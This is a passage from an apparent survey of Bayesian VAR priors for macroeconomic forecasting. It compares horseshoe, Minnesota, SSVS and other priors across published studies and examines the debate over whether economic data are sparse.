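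To test the model, Dunson hid 30 of the 100 series in each quarter from 2021 to 2025 and predicted them from the other 70 in the same quarter. The model's mean squared error was 0.563, compared with 0.592 for a two-step method that estimates the VAR first and then a sparse precision matrix from its residuals. The difference was not statistically significant, and with 29 series the two-step method did slightly better. A factor model of the covariance matrix had an error of 218.8 with 100 series, because inverting its estimate magnified the errors in it. Its sampler also crashed in all eight long runs, so Dunson used shorter ones.

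These figures measure how well a model fills in missing series, not how well it forecasts. The inverse covariance is needed for a joint log predictive score but not for a point forecast. The model also assumes constant error variances over a period that includes the 2008 crisis and the pandemic.

Dunson's treatment of the lags is a further drawback for forecasting. With as many series as quarters, Dunson writes the 100 × 100 matrix of lag coefficients as a product of two matrices with three columns each, which reduces the numbers to estimate from 10,000 to 600. Such a matrix cannot contain a separate large own-lag coefficient for each series, a coefficient that Chan's prior and the semi-global prior protect.

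### Shrinking changes in coefficients

When coefficients drift, the forecaster has to shrink their changes as well as their levels. Huber and colleagues' model, described in the previous section, gives each coefficient a starting value and a drift of size ω_j. *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) applies one lag-specific scale to both, so coefficients on distant lags tend to start near zero and stay there.

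A constant ω_j allows many small changes or many large ones, but not a long calm period with one sudden break. Prüser (2020), in *A global-local prior for time-varying parameter VARs and monetary policy*, puts a horseshoe on each quarter's change instead:

β_j(t) = β_j(t−1) + change, where the change is N(0, τ_j²·λ_j(t)²)

The scales τ_j and λ_j(t) both have half-Cauchy priors. τ_j sets how much coefficient j moves overall, and λ_j(t) allows a large move in a single quarter. The conventional prior keeps the variance of the changes constant over time, with a prior mean of 0.01² for lag coefficients. At that variance, a jump of 0.3 is 30 standard deviations. Under the horseshoe with τ_j = 0.01, the same jump needs a λ_j(t) of about 30, and the half-Cauchy prior gives a value at least that large in about 2% of quarters.

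Prüser estimated a VAR with two lags for US inflation, GDP growth and a short-term interest rate from 1958 to 2019. The horseshoe produced more variation in the coefficients, and more abrupt changes, than the conventional prior. This flexibility reduces accuracy when changes are gradual. In data simulated with gradual changes, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 0.16 under the horseshoe and 0.04 under the conventional prior. With abrupt changes, the errors were 0.21 and 1.18.

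Most of these gaps came from the intercepts. Excluding the intercepts, the errors were 0.03 and 0.05 with abrupt changes, and 0.03 and 0.02 with gradual ones. Prüser generated the abrupt data from the horseshoe's own estimates and the gradual data from the conventional prior's, so each prior had an advantage on one set. The study did not compare forecasts.

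## How the priors compare in forecasting

The horseshoe and related priors forecast best in some published comparisons, the Minnesota prior forecasts best in others, and inclusion indicators rarely rank first. Much of this variation comes from choices that have little to do with sparsity, such as the number of lags, the prior on the error covariance, and whether own and cross lags share a global scale.

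### The horseshoe in a small VAR

Follett and Yu (2017), in *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior*, ran one of the first forecasting tests of the horseshoe in a VAR. They used eight quarterly US series from 1960 to 2010, covering output, prices, employment, unemployment, money and a one-year interest rate. With four lags, the model has 256 coefficients. Their horseshoe prior has a separate global scale for each equation.

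The main competitor is a prior with inclusion indicators, an exact-zero spike, a slab variance of 9 and a separate q to estimate in each equation. The others are a ridge prior with variance 9, a Laplace prior and a Student-t prior. All five models have stochastic volatility. The table gives root mean squared errors for about 50 one-quarter-ahead forecasts between 1999 and 2010, divided by those of a least-squares VAR.

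| Series | Ridge | Laplace | Student-t | Indicators | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year Treasury rate | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GDP | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GDP deflator | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Money stock (M2) | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Average of all eight series | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

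The horseshoe had the smallest error for six of the eight series, and the indicator prior for the other two. On average the horseshoe's errors were 2.7% smaller than the indicator prior's, a gap that could easily be due to chance with about 50 forecasts. Both did clearly better than the older priors.

Those older priors were weak benchmarks, however. Follett and Yu standardized the series, so a coefficient of 1 is large. A ridge prior with a variance of 9 shrinks an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 by only about 0.1%. The ridge model is therefore almost a least-squares VAR with stochastic volatility. The Laplace and Student-t priors also have fixed scales, so the data cannot increase the overall shrinkage. The comparison did not include a Minnesota prior.

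The horseshoe also took about a twentieth of the computing time of the indicator prior. The sampler for the indicator prior may also have explored the possible models poorly. In the equation for M1, a narrower measure of money, 29 of the 32 exclusion probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Such certainty is surprising because lags of economic series are highly correlated. The sampler may have seldom exchanged one predictor for a similar one.

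### The Minnesota prior in larger VARs

Koop (2010), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, used a US data set with 168 series to compare several priors designed for small VARs. In the version published in 2013, he concluded that the simple Minnesota prior typically forecast well in medium and large VARs, making it an attractive alternative to priors that need far more computing.

Cross, Hou and Poon (2020), in *Macroeconomic forecasting with large Bayesian VARs*, tested whether the later global-local priors change this conclusion. They compared the Dirichlet-Laplace, horseshoe and normal-gamma priors with SSVS and with a Minnesota prior whose constants they estimated from the data. The three newer priors did not systematically improve on the two older ones in either point or density forecasts, on small or large data sets.

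Huber and Feldkircher had reached a different result a year earlier, when their normal-gamma priors forecast US data better than a Minnesota prior with estimated constants. The studies differ in too many details for their results alone to explain the conflict. A comparison that changes one detail at a time on the same data is more useful.

### Twenty-one US series

Gruber and Kastner published such a comparison in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. They combined 18 versions of the priors with one to five lags, for a total of 90 models. All have stochastic volatility and put the prior on the reduced-form coefficients. The scores cover the joint density forecasts of all 21 series in the 161 quarters from 1980:Q1 to 2020:Q1.

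The table gives total log predictive scores, as differences from the fixed Minnesota prior with four lags. "Learned" means that the data determine the constants a_own and a_cross. "Grouped" marks the semi-global version of a prior.

| Prior | 1 lag | 2 lags | 3 lags | 4 lags | 5 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed | −63.4 | −18.8 | −8.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Minnesota, learned | −46.5 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
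| Horseshoe, ungrouped | −55.6 | −18.8 | −7.1 | −39.4 | −39.5 |
| Horseshoe, grouped | −26.0 | 23.6 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 41.8 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace, ungrouped | −39.6 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 2.7 | −7.7 |
| Normal-gamma, grouped | −24.7 | 37.6 | 28.1 | 8.7 | −24.8 |
| R2D2, grouped | −17.7 | 44.4 | 32.6 | 13.3 | −7.4 |
| SSVS, q = 0.5 | −65.1 | −29.2 | −38.9 | −55.4 | −80.3 |

The grouped horseshoe with four lags has the highest score of all 90 models. It beats the benchmark by 54.3 points, or 0.34 points per quarter, which means that it assigned about 40% more density to the outcomes in an average quarter. But the score covers 21 series jointly, so the gain per series is about 0.016 points per quarter. A forecaster would gain roughly as much from a forecast distribution that was 1.6% narrower and still well calibrated.

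Grouping makes a large difference to the horseshoe's forecasts. The ungrouped horseshoe scores worse than the fixed Minnesota prior with four lags. It loses 32 points when the fourth lag is added, probably because the extra useless coefficients pull down its single global scale. The grouped horseshoe gains 14 points from the fourth lag and loses only 13 from the fifth.

Using four lags favors the horseshoe over the other grouped priors, which do best with two. The grouped horseshoe leads grouped R2D2 by 41 points at four lags, and by 10 points when each prior uses its best lag length. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which lag length would be best for either prior.

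Gruber and Kastner conclude that the ungrouped global-local priors do not forecast more accurately than the learned Minnesota prior. Their results support this clearly for the horseshoe but less clearly for the others. For example, the ungrouped Dirichlet-Laplace prior scored 3 points higher than the learned Minnesota prior with two lags, 15 points higher with three, and 16 points lower with four.

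Estimating the Minnesota constants improved the score at every lag length, by 17 to 27 points. For R2D2, estimating the parameter a, which controls the peak at zero, helped only with grouping. It raised the grouped version's score from 5.5 to 44.4 with two lags, but lowered the ungrouped version's score from 7.1 to −24.7 with four lags. A single value of a seems to have the same weakness as a single global scale.

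### Why SSVS scored lowest

The SSVS results depend on an extreme choice of spike and slab. Gruber and Kastner set the standard deviations of the spike and slab to 0.01 and 100 times a preliminary standard deviation for each coefficient, instead of the common 0.1 and 10. With q = 0.5, a single coefficient's posterior inclusion probability reaches one half only when its estimate is 3.0 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.17 under the common choice. The slab variance is also 100 million times the spike variance, far above the limit of 10,000 that George and McCulloch advised for the sampler.

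The wide slab leaves included coefficients almost unshrunk, so the model has little protection against noise in the estimates it keeps. With four lags, estimating q worsened the score from −55.4 to −94.9, and estimating a separate q for each group improved it only to −62.8. These figures are good evidence against this SSVS prior but weaker evidence against inclusion indicators in general.

### The change around 2008

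The priors' relative performance changed over time, which the total scores don't show. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, the learned Minnesota prior was very competitive, and the grouped horseshoe was the only sparse prior that kept up with it. After the crisis, the grouped global-local priors scored much higher than the learned Minnesota prior. Gruber and Kastner therefore see no general answer to whether sparse or dense priors forecast economic data better.

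The larger estimation sample, as well as the crisis, may have contributed to the change in scores. The sample grew from 81 quarters at the start to about 190 by 2008, and in their simulations sparse priors gain more from extra data than the Minnesota prior does when the true model is sparse. But that gain should build up gradually, and the scores changed fairly abruptly.

A forecaster who does not know which prior will do best can average over them. Gruber and Kastner applied dynamic model averaging, with a forgetting factor of 0.99, to 30 models: the two Minnesota priors and four grouped global-local priors, each with one to five lags. Until the end of the 2000s, the largest weight alternated between the learned Minnesota prior and the grouped horseshoe. From 2010 to 2015, R2D2 with two lags had nearly all the weight. At the end of the sample, it shared the weight equally with the four-lag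 horseshoe.

The average was practically never worse than any single model. Each of the 30 models starts with a weight of 1/30, so without forgetting, the average density is at least 1/30 of the best model's density. The average can therefore trail the best model by at most ln 30, or 3.4 points, over the whole period. This bound does not hold exactly with a forgetting factor of 0.99, but forgetting also lets the weights move faster when the best model changes. A loss of about 3 points is small for a forecaster choosing between priors whose scores differ by 50 points or more.

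Gruber and Kastner also computed the weights from the joint density of only GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. These weights were spread over more models, and after 2010 the grouped Dirichlet-Laplace prior had the largest, though it had practically no weight when they scored all 21 series. So the best prior depends on which series a forecaster cares about.

### Sparse and dense simulated data

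Simulated data can be used to measure how much each prior loses when its assumption is wrong. Gruber and Kastner simulated VARs with 20 series, drawing 20 data sets for each setting. In every setting, 80% of the own-lag coefficients are nonzero. In the sparse case, 10% of the cross-lag coefficients are nonzero, with mean and standard deviation 0.3. In the dense case, 80% are nonzero, but their mean and standard deviation are only 0.01. In an intermediate case, the cross-lag effects average 0.1.

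The table gives root mean squared errors of the estimated coefficients for samples of 50 and 200 observations. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Prior | Sparse, 50 | Sparse, 200 | Intermediate, 50 | Intermediate, 200 | Dense, 50 | Dense, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed | 5.64 | 4.03 | 5.09 | 4.08 | 3.18 | 2.59 |
| Minnesota, learned | 5.46 | 4.13 | 5.56 | 4.07 | 3.27 | 2.00 |
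| Horseshoe, ungrouped | 5.26 | 2.24 | 5.72 | 3.55 | 4.06 | 2.63 |
| Horseshoe, grouped | 3.89 | 1.76 | 5.23 | 3.31 | 3.10 | 2.10 |
| SSVS, q = 0.5 | 5.54 | 2.67 | 5.95 | 4.31 | 4.09 | 2.96 |

With 200 observations, the grouped horseshoe's error is 57% smaller than the learned Minnesota prior's when the true model is sparse, and only 5% larger when it is dense. A forecaster who is unsure which case applies therefore risks much less with the grouped horseshoe. The ungrouped horseshoe is riskier, because its error in the dense case is 32% larger than the learned Minnesota prior's.

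When the true model is sparse, more data help the Minnesota prior much less than the grouped horseshoe. Increasing the sample from 50 to 200 observations reduces error by 24% for the learned version of the Minnesota prior and by 55% for the grouped horseshoe. The Minnesota prior shrinks useful and useless cross lags alike, and four times as much data only partly makes up for this.

The simulations favor grouping in two ways. The own lags are dense in every case, which is the pattern the grouped prior assumes. The dense cross lags are also tiny, so shrinking the whole group heavily does little harm. A VAR in which many cross lags had moderate effects would be a harder test. In the intermediate case, which comes closest to this, the fixed Minnesota prior had the smallest error with 50 observations, but the grouped horseshoe did better with 200.

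### Why the studies disagree

The table uses Gruber and Kastner's results to show how much each modeling choice changes the total log predictive score when the others stay fixed.

| Change in the model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Learned Minnesota → grouped horseshoe, four lags | +36 |
| Ungrouped → grouped horseshoe, four lags | +94 |
| Ungrouped → grouped horseshoe, two lags | +42 |
| Fixed → learned Minnesota, four lags | +18 |
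| One lag → four lags, fixed Minnesota | +63 |
| Horseshoe → wide normal prior on the contemporaneous weights, learned Minnesota, four lags | −69 |

The change that matters for the debate about sparse and dense priors, from the learned Minnesota prior to the grouped horseshoe, is smaller than most of the others. Studies that use different lag lengths, groups or covariance priors can therefore easily rank the priors differently.

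Huber and Feldkircher's wide normal prior on the contemporaneous weights probably explains much of the conflict with their study. In Gruber and Kastner's results with four lags, the learned Minnesota prior scores −50 when the weights have a wide normal prior, while a normal-gamma prior on both the lag coefficients and the weights scores +4. When both models use the same prior on the weights, the Minnesota prior scores higher, by 18 to −4 with a horseshoe and by −50 to −73 with the wide normal. The normal-gamma prior therefore scores higher only when the Minnesota prior is paired with a worse covariance prior.

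The effect of choosing structural or reduced-form coefficients is harder to assess, because Gruber and Kastner left a direct comparison of the two to future research.

The studies also scored forecasts differently. Follett and Yu measured only the accuracy of point forecasts for eight series. Gruber and Kastner scored forecasts of 21 series jointly, and their score depends heavily on the forecast correlations between the series, which do not affect squared errors. They evaluated only one-quarter-ahead forecasts, and their sample ends just before the pandemic's effects appear in the data.

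### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Heaps and colleagues compared five priors in their 20-series VAR for the United States. They fitted the models to 156 quarters from 1959 onwards and held out the next 40, up to the end of 2007, to test forecasts one, two, four and eight quarters ahead. Two priors have spike-and-slab distributions for the cross lags, and one of them also restricts the VAR to stable coefficients. The other three do not impose sparsity. They are a Minnesota prior with a fixed error covariance, a normal prior with a Wishart prior on the inverse error covariance, and a prior that imposes only stability.

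The comparison used the log score and the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome, to evaluate forecasts of GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The Minnesota and normal priors did worst, especially at long horizons, because none of their posterior draws was stable. Under the spike-and-slab prior without the restriction, every draw was stable, and the forecasts were much better. Combining sparsity with the restriction gave the best result for most scores and horizons.

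This result supports indicators more strongly than Gruber and Kastner's does, but the competition was weaker. The Minnesota prior had fixed constants and a fixed diagonal error covariance, and the models had no stochastic volatility. The long horizons also favor any prior that keeps the VAR stable, whether or not the coefficients are truly sparse. Even without sparsity, the stability restriction gave clearly better forecasts than the unrestricted normal prior.

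Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn (2025), in *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression*, used single equations instead of a VAR, with either about 20 or up to 56 predictors. Their benchmark is an autoregression with two lags and an almost flat prior. In the large model without stochastic volatility, the horseshoe, Dirichlet-Laplace and lasso priors performed best at several horizons. Adding stochastic volatility consistently made the forecasts worse, particularly with many predictors, although most recent VAR studies of US data include it. Even with the best priors, the models did not forecast sudden rises in inflation well.

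The choice of prior may hardly matter for monthly inflation. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) forecast the 12-month inflation rate in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, with about 20 predictors for each. The table gives root mean squared errors for the United States, from up to 470 monthly forecasts between 1986 and 2025. The normal-Wishart prior is a natural conjugate prior. The ARIMA model predicts the change in inflation from the previous month's change. The random forest, a machine-learning method, builds the forecast distribution from similar past months.

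| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, diffuse prior | 0.489 | 0.935 | 1.317 | 1.933 |
| VAR, Minnesota prior | 0.486 | 0.935 | 1.318 | 1.931 |
| VAR, normal-Wishart prior | 0.483 | 0.920 | 1.307 | 1.921 |
| ARIMA | 0.362 | 0.849 | 1.254 | 1.873 |
| Random forest | 0.590 | 0.924 | 1.173 | 1.341 |

The three priors differ by less than 2% at every horizon, and the ARIMA model beats all of them. The diffuse prior barely shrinks the coefficients, so the near tie suggests that overfitting was not the main problem. The longer monthly samples may be one reason, since the first US estimation window has more than 300 observations. The VARs' forecast distributions were also too narrow. Their calibration failed most clearly around the 2008 crisis for US inflation, and when prices surged after the pandemic for euro-area inflation. Grob and colleagues did not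 test a horseshoe or any other global-local prior.

### What recent papers use

Several papers from 2026 still use a Minnesota prior or a natural conjugate prior by default when the prior is not their main subject. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, use a Minnesota prior with two estimated constants for 20 US series and four lags. They justify this choice by saying that the forecasting results of Cross and colleagues demonstrate its superiority over the Dirichlet-Laplace and horseshoe priors. That somewhat overstates the original finding that the newer priors do not systematically do better. Hiraki, Chib and Omori's VAR also does not use the structural form in which Cross and colleagues tested the priors.

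*Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) uses "a standard Minnesota prior" in a three-series VAR with four lags and chooses the prior's constants by log predictive score. *MACROCAST* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model pretrained on time series, uses a natural conjugate prior for its Bayesian VAR, citing earlier work that applied this prior successfully to very large sets of series. This prior treats own and cross lags alike, so it is easier to beat than a learned Minnesota prior or a grouped horseshoe.

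Researchers looking for a few strong links among many series tend to choose sparse priors. Dunson, following a 2020 paper by Kastner and Huber, puts a Dirichlet-Laplace prior on each equation of a VAR because the prior shrinks the many irrelevant coefficients heavily and leaves the few large ones almost unchanged. Dunson chooses the prior for this shape, not for its forecasting record. With 100 series and one lag, Dunson's default for the parameter a is 1/10,000, which makes the prior extremely sparse.

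Dunson also draws the scales of the Dirichlet-Laplace prior in the corrected order that *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (2025) established. Forecast comparisons that used the original sampling steps may have given inaccurate results for this prior.

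## Are economic data sparse?

Forecast comparisons give only indirect evidence on sparsity, because lag lengths, groups and covariance priors affect the scores as much as sparsity does. A more direct approach is to estimate how many predictors belong in the model. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri did this for six well-known data sets in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021) and found clear evidence of sparsity in only one. Economists still disagree about whether this result comes from the data or the prior.

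### Learning selection and shrinkage together

A forecaster with many predictors can limit overfitting by dropping predictors or by shrinking their coefficients. A method that can only drop predictors will tend to choose a small model even when the true model is not sparse, because it has no other way to limit overfitting. Giannone and colleagues therefore use a prior that allows both, and estimate from the data how much of each to apply.

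They scale every predictor to a variance of 1 and use the spike-and-slab prior with an exact-zero spike. The slab variance is σ²v, where σ² is the error variance. A constant and a few other terms always stay in the model. The inclusion probability q has a uniform prior. A sensible prior for v is harder to choose, so they put a uniform prior on the share of variance that the K predictors explain:

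R² = qKv / (qKv + 1)

The R2D2 prior relies on the same link between R² and the coefficients' variances. Solving for v gives

v = R² / [(1 − R²) · qK]

For a given R², a larger q therefore means a narrower slab. The table shows this for 130 predictors, 659 observations and an R² of 0.25. The last column is calculated with the one-coefficient formula for uncorrelated predictors.

| Expected number of predictors | q | Standard deviation of the slab | Shrinkage of each included estimate |
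|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.26σ | 2% |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.11σ | 12% |
| 130 | 1 | 0.05σ | 37% |

With q = 1, the model is a ridge regression on all the predictors.

A wide slab favors exclusion, so fixing v in advance could settle the question of sparsity before the forecaster sees any data. For an estimate two standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor for inclusion is 0.29 if the slab's standard deviation is σ, and 2.0 with the 30-predictor slab.

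### Results for six data sets

The table lists the data sets and the value of q at which the posterior peaks.

| Outcome | Observations | Candidate predictors | Peak of the posterior for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 659 | 130 | about 0.23 |
| GDP growth across countries, 1960–85 | 90 | 60 | near 1 |
| US equity premium (stock returns above the Treasury bill rate) | 68 | 16 | 1, but almost flat |
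| Monthly returns of individual US stocks | 1.4 million | 144 | between 0 and 1 |
| Murder rates in US states | 576 | 284 | close to 0 |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 312 | 138 | near 1 |

Only the murder data look sparse. One predictor, squared income, enters the model in 65% of posterior draws, another enters in about 10%, and the rest rarely appear. The equity data contain almost no information about q, so they favor neither sparse nor dense models.

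For industrial production, a q of 0.23 implies about 30 useful predictors out of 130. Giannone and colleagues found no predictor that was systematically excluded, whereas about 100 would have inclusion probabilities near zero if the useful ones were always the same 30. Many monthly indicators carry similar information, so the sampler includes one in some draws and a close substitute in others. The data are therefore fairly informative about the size of the model but not about which predictors belong in it.

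Clearer patterns appeared among draws with a very low q, where some predictors stood out and others dropped out more consistently. A researcher who assumes from the start that only a few predictors matter would thus see a sharper selection than the data justify.

### Does the method recover the truth?

Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations and 100 correlated predictors, of which 5, 10 or 100 had nonzero coefficients. The predictors explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the variance, matching the range in the six data sets. At 25% and 50%, the posterior for q usually peaked close to the true share of nonzero coefficients, including when all 100 predictors mattered. In that dense case, the lasso greatly overstated sparsity because it set many small but real coefficients to zero.

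At 5%, the posterior usually peaked at zero regardless of how many predictors mattered, so weak predictability makes data look sparse in this design. This could matter for the murder data, although their very narrow posterior suggests that they are informative.

The method also worked when the simulations broke its assumptions, for example with heavy-tailed errors whose variance depended on the predictors. A 2021 supplement to the article adds simulations with coefficients drawn from Laplace and two-peaked distributions. In another design, five predictors had large effects and the other 95 had tiny effects instead of none. The posterior for q stayed close to the true level of sparsity in all of these simulations.

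The method gave misleading results in one design, where common factors drove all the predictors and the few useful predictors were almost identical to those factors. The useless predictors were noisy mixtures of the same factors, which explained half of their variance on average. With five factors and 95 useless predictors, a weighted sum of the useless ones can reproduce about 95% of the variance of each factor, because their separate noise largely averages out. A dense model then fits nearly as well as the true sparse one. When the predictors explained 25% of the outcome's variance, the posterior for q often peaked at high values. The method still worked when they explained 50%. It also worked when all the predictors had a correlation of 0.9 with each other.

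Giannone and colleagues consider this design extreme and question whether the result is a failure, since the dense model is a good approximation in this case. That defense is reasonable for forecasting but not for counting the predictors that matter. Economic data sets often include a total alongside many of its components, so near-copies of this kind are plausible.

### Forecasts from small and large models

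The uniform prior on q gives every model size the same probability, so the posterior probability of a size measures how well models of that size forecast one step ahead. By this measure, models with only a few predictors did worse than larger ones in every data set except the murder data, though the differences were small for the equity premium.

Giannone and colleagues then forecast observations that they had left out of the estimation. For industrial production, they estimated the model on data up to the end of 1969, forecast the 12 months of 1970, and repeated this with one more year of data each time, for 45 rounds. For growth across countries, they estimated it on a random half of the countries and predicted the other half, 100 times. They compared these approaches:

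- an average over all models, weighted by posterior probability
- the same average restricted to models with at most 5 or 10 predictors
- the single most probable model with at most 5 or 10 predictors
- single models chosen by the lasso or by stepwise methods
- a ridge regression with every predictor

The restricted averages generally did worse than the full average, again except on the murder data. The single small models typically did even worse, and a lasso or stepwise model slightly beat the full average in only a few cases. For individual stock returns, all the methods had nearly the same squared error.

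Models with a low squared error usually also had a high log predictive score. The court rulings were an exception, because ridge had a high log score there as a result of its forecast distributions being wider when its point forecasts were poor.

Giannone and colleagues compared the full average with the single model that, in hindsight, forecast the left-out observations best. The full average had a squared error 25% higher for industrial production, 29% higher for growth across countries and 45% higher for the court rulings, but only 5% higher for murder rates. No forecaster could have known in advance which model to pick, and some of the gap arises because the best model was chosen on the same observations used to score it.

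These results are stronger evidence for model averaging than for dense models. The full average includes many sparse models, and an average over different sparse models uses many predictors even if each model has only a few. Comparing the full and restricted averages gives better evidence on model size, because both account for uncertainty about which predictors to include.

### Noise predictors and heavier tails

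*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (Fava and Lopes, 2020) re-estimated the model on five of the six data sets, leaving out the individual stock returns. It argues that the prior itself produces the dense results. With a narrow slab, as in Korobilis's VAR with a Minnesota prior, a predictor that contributes nothing can have a high inclusion probability.

In the equity data, two predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, although their coefficients, when included, were distributed tightly and symmetrically around zero. A third predictor, whose coefficient was clearly away from zero, had an inclusion probability of only 53%.

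To test this further, they added two columns of random numbers to each data set. The table shows how often the model included them.

| Data set | First noise predictor | Second noise predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Murder rates | 2% | 4% |
| Industrial production | 12% | 21% |
| Court rulings | 20% | 19% |
| Growth across countries | 56% | 55% |
| Equity premium | 71% | 48% |

In the growth data, only four of the 60 real predictors had lower inclusion probabilities than the noise. In the equity data, one noise predictor had the third-highest probability of all 18 predictors and the other had the lowest. Fava and Lopes drew the random numbers only once for each data set, so the 71% may reflect an unusually strong chance correlation.

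The high rates do not prove that the estimate of q is wrong. Suppose that q is 0.7 and the predictors explain half the variance of growth across the 90 countries. The slab variance is then about 0.024σ², and the squared standard error is about 0.011σ² if the predictors are uncorrelated. The Bayes factor for including a predictor whose estimate is exactly zero is 0.56, and the prior odds are 0.7/0.3, so its inclusion probability is 57%. Any useless predictor would have about this probability in an otherwise dense model.

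The experiment shows that an inclusion probability above one half is weak evidence that a predictor matters. It also suggests that 90 countries are too few to distinguish 60 slightly useful predictors from a mixture of useful and useless ones.

Fava and Lopes also replaced the normal slab with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. They did this by adding a local scale to each included coefficient:

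β_j ~ N(0, σ²vλ_j²) with probability q, where λ_j² ~ IG(d/2, d/2)

Here d is the slab's degrees of freedom. With d = 500 the slab is practically normal, and with d = 4 its tails are very heavy. For the court rulings, the number of the 138 predictors with an inclusion probability above one half fell from 106 with the normal slab to 30 with d = 4. For industrial production, only 7 of the 130 predictors were above one half with d = 4. Some predictors that the model had often included under the normal slab usually dropped out with d = 4, while others kept their high probabilities. In the equity data, two predictors remained above one half.

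Seven predictors with inclusion probabilities above one half could indicate a sparse model, as Fava and Lopes suggest, but they could also occur in a larger one. If those seven had a probability of 0.8 and the other 123 had 0.15, the expected number of predictors would be 24, not far from the original estimate of 30. Most industrial-production predictors must already have been below one half with the normal slab, since their average probability was about 0.23. Close substitutes can also all fall below one half, like the two interest rates in the median-model example.

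Giannone and colleagues tried another flexible slab, a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution. They reported results similar to their original ones but did not publish the estimates. Like the Student-t slab, this mixture allows a few large coefficients without widening the slab for the others, yet only the Student-t slab led to clearly sparser results. The results evidently depend on the shape of the slab, and the data do not show which shape is right.

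Fava and Lopes also simulated data the size of the equity data, with 68 observations and 16 predictors, three of which mattered. Both kinds of slab identified the right three when these explained about 78% or 46% of the variance. When they explained only 28%, both slabs made mistakes. The normal slab gave two useless predictors inclusion probabilities above one half. The slab with d = 4 did not, but it gave one of the useful predictors a probability below one half.

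Fava and Lopes say their results are consistent with the conclusion that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. Their criticism weakens the stronger claim that the growth, equity and court data are dense, but does not affect a more modest statement by Giannone and colleagues that reasonable priors exist under which the posterior is not sparse.

### Sparser priors give sparser posteriors

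Gruber and Kastner found the same dependence on the prior in their VAR for 21 US series. Their scale of sparseness, from 0 (dense) to 1 (sparse), is the Hoyer measure, which for n coefficients is

H = [√n − Σ_j |β_j| / √(Σ_j β_j²)] / (√n − 1)

The measure does not need exact zeros, so it also works for continuous priors. For example, the coefficients 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an H of 0.72.

For the SSVS prior, H rises from 0.45 when q is 0.5 to 0.95 when q is 0.01. After estimating the VAR, Gruber and Kastner calculated H for every posterior draw. The table gives the averages for the model with four lags.

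| Prior | Own lags, first lag | Own lags, fourth lag | Cross lags, first lag | Cross lags, fourth lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Horseshoe, ungrouped | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Horseshoe, grouped | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Dirichlet-Laplace, ungrouped | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| SSVS, q = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

At the first own lag, the data are informative and all five priors give similar results. At the fourth, the results range from 0.26 to 0.77. Twenty-one independent draws from a normal distribution with a common variance would have an average H of about 0.25, so the Minnesota posterior for these coefficients looks just like its prior. The same coefficients look sparse under the ungrouped horseshoe.

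The cross lags also look much denser under the Minnesota prior than under the others. The figure of 0.60 overstates their sparsity because H depends on the variables' units. A VAR that mixes growth rates and interest rates has coefficients of very different sizes, which raises H even if every predictor is equally useful. Gruber and Kastner conclude that it is "delusive" to judge sparsity mainly from posterior quantities, and they rely on forecasts instead.

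### How many predictors matter

The number of nonzero coefficients is informative only if some coefficients are exactly zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that this happens in social science. In *Contribution to the discussion of "Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis"*, he describes the truth in that field as a continuous mix of effects, some of them too small to detect. On this view, all 130 predictors of industrial production have some effect, and a q of 0.23 measures the share with effects large enough to be worth estimating, which would rise with more data.

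The number of nonzero coefficients also depends on how the researcher represents the predictors. Giannone and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on the first principal component, the weighted sum of the predictors that captures most of their common variation. The model has one nonzero coefficient if the predictors are principal components, but many if they are the original series. Giannone and colleagues study sparsity in the original series because most economists who select variables also work with the original series. VARs have a similar ambiguity, since the coefficient on a cross lag can be zero in the reduced form and nonzero in the structural form.

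Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measure how much such choices matter when researchers use the lasso to select control variables. One of their three applications uses the abortion and crime data behind the sparse murder result. Some of the controls are redundant, so a researcher has to drop a few, and there are about 3 × 10¹² ways to do so. The choice does not affect the least squares estimates, but in the murder regression it moved the lasso-based estimate of the effect of abortion between −0.06 and −0.23, a range slightly wider than one standard error.

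They also test sparsity directly when there are fewer controls than observations. One test checks whether the lasso leaves much larger residuals than least squares, and the other whether the two methods give significantly different estimates of the effect of interest. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three applications. For five outcomes, writing the controls in other ways did not prevent rejection.

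These rejections cast doubt on sparsity in the one data set that had looked sparse, but they do not directly contradict the earlier result, because the tests also cover the equation that predicts the abortion rate from the controls. A few controls could be enough to predict murder rates even if many are needed to predict abortion rates.

### Which predictors matter

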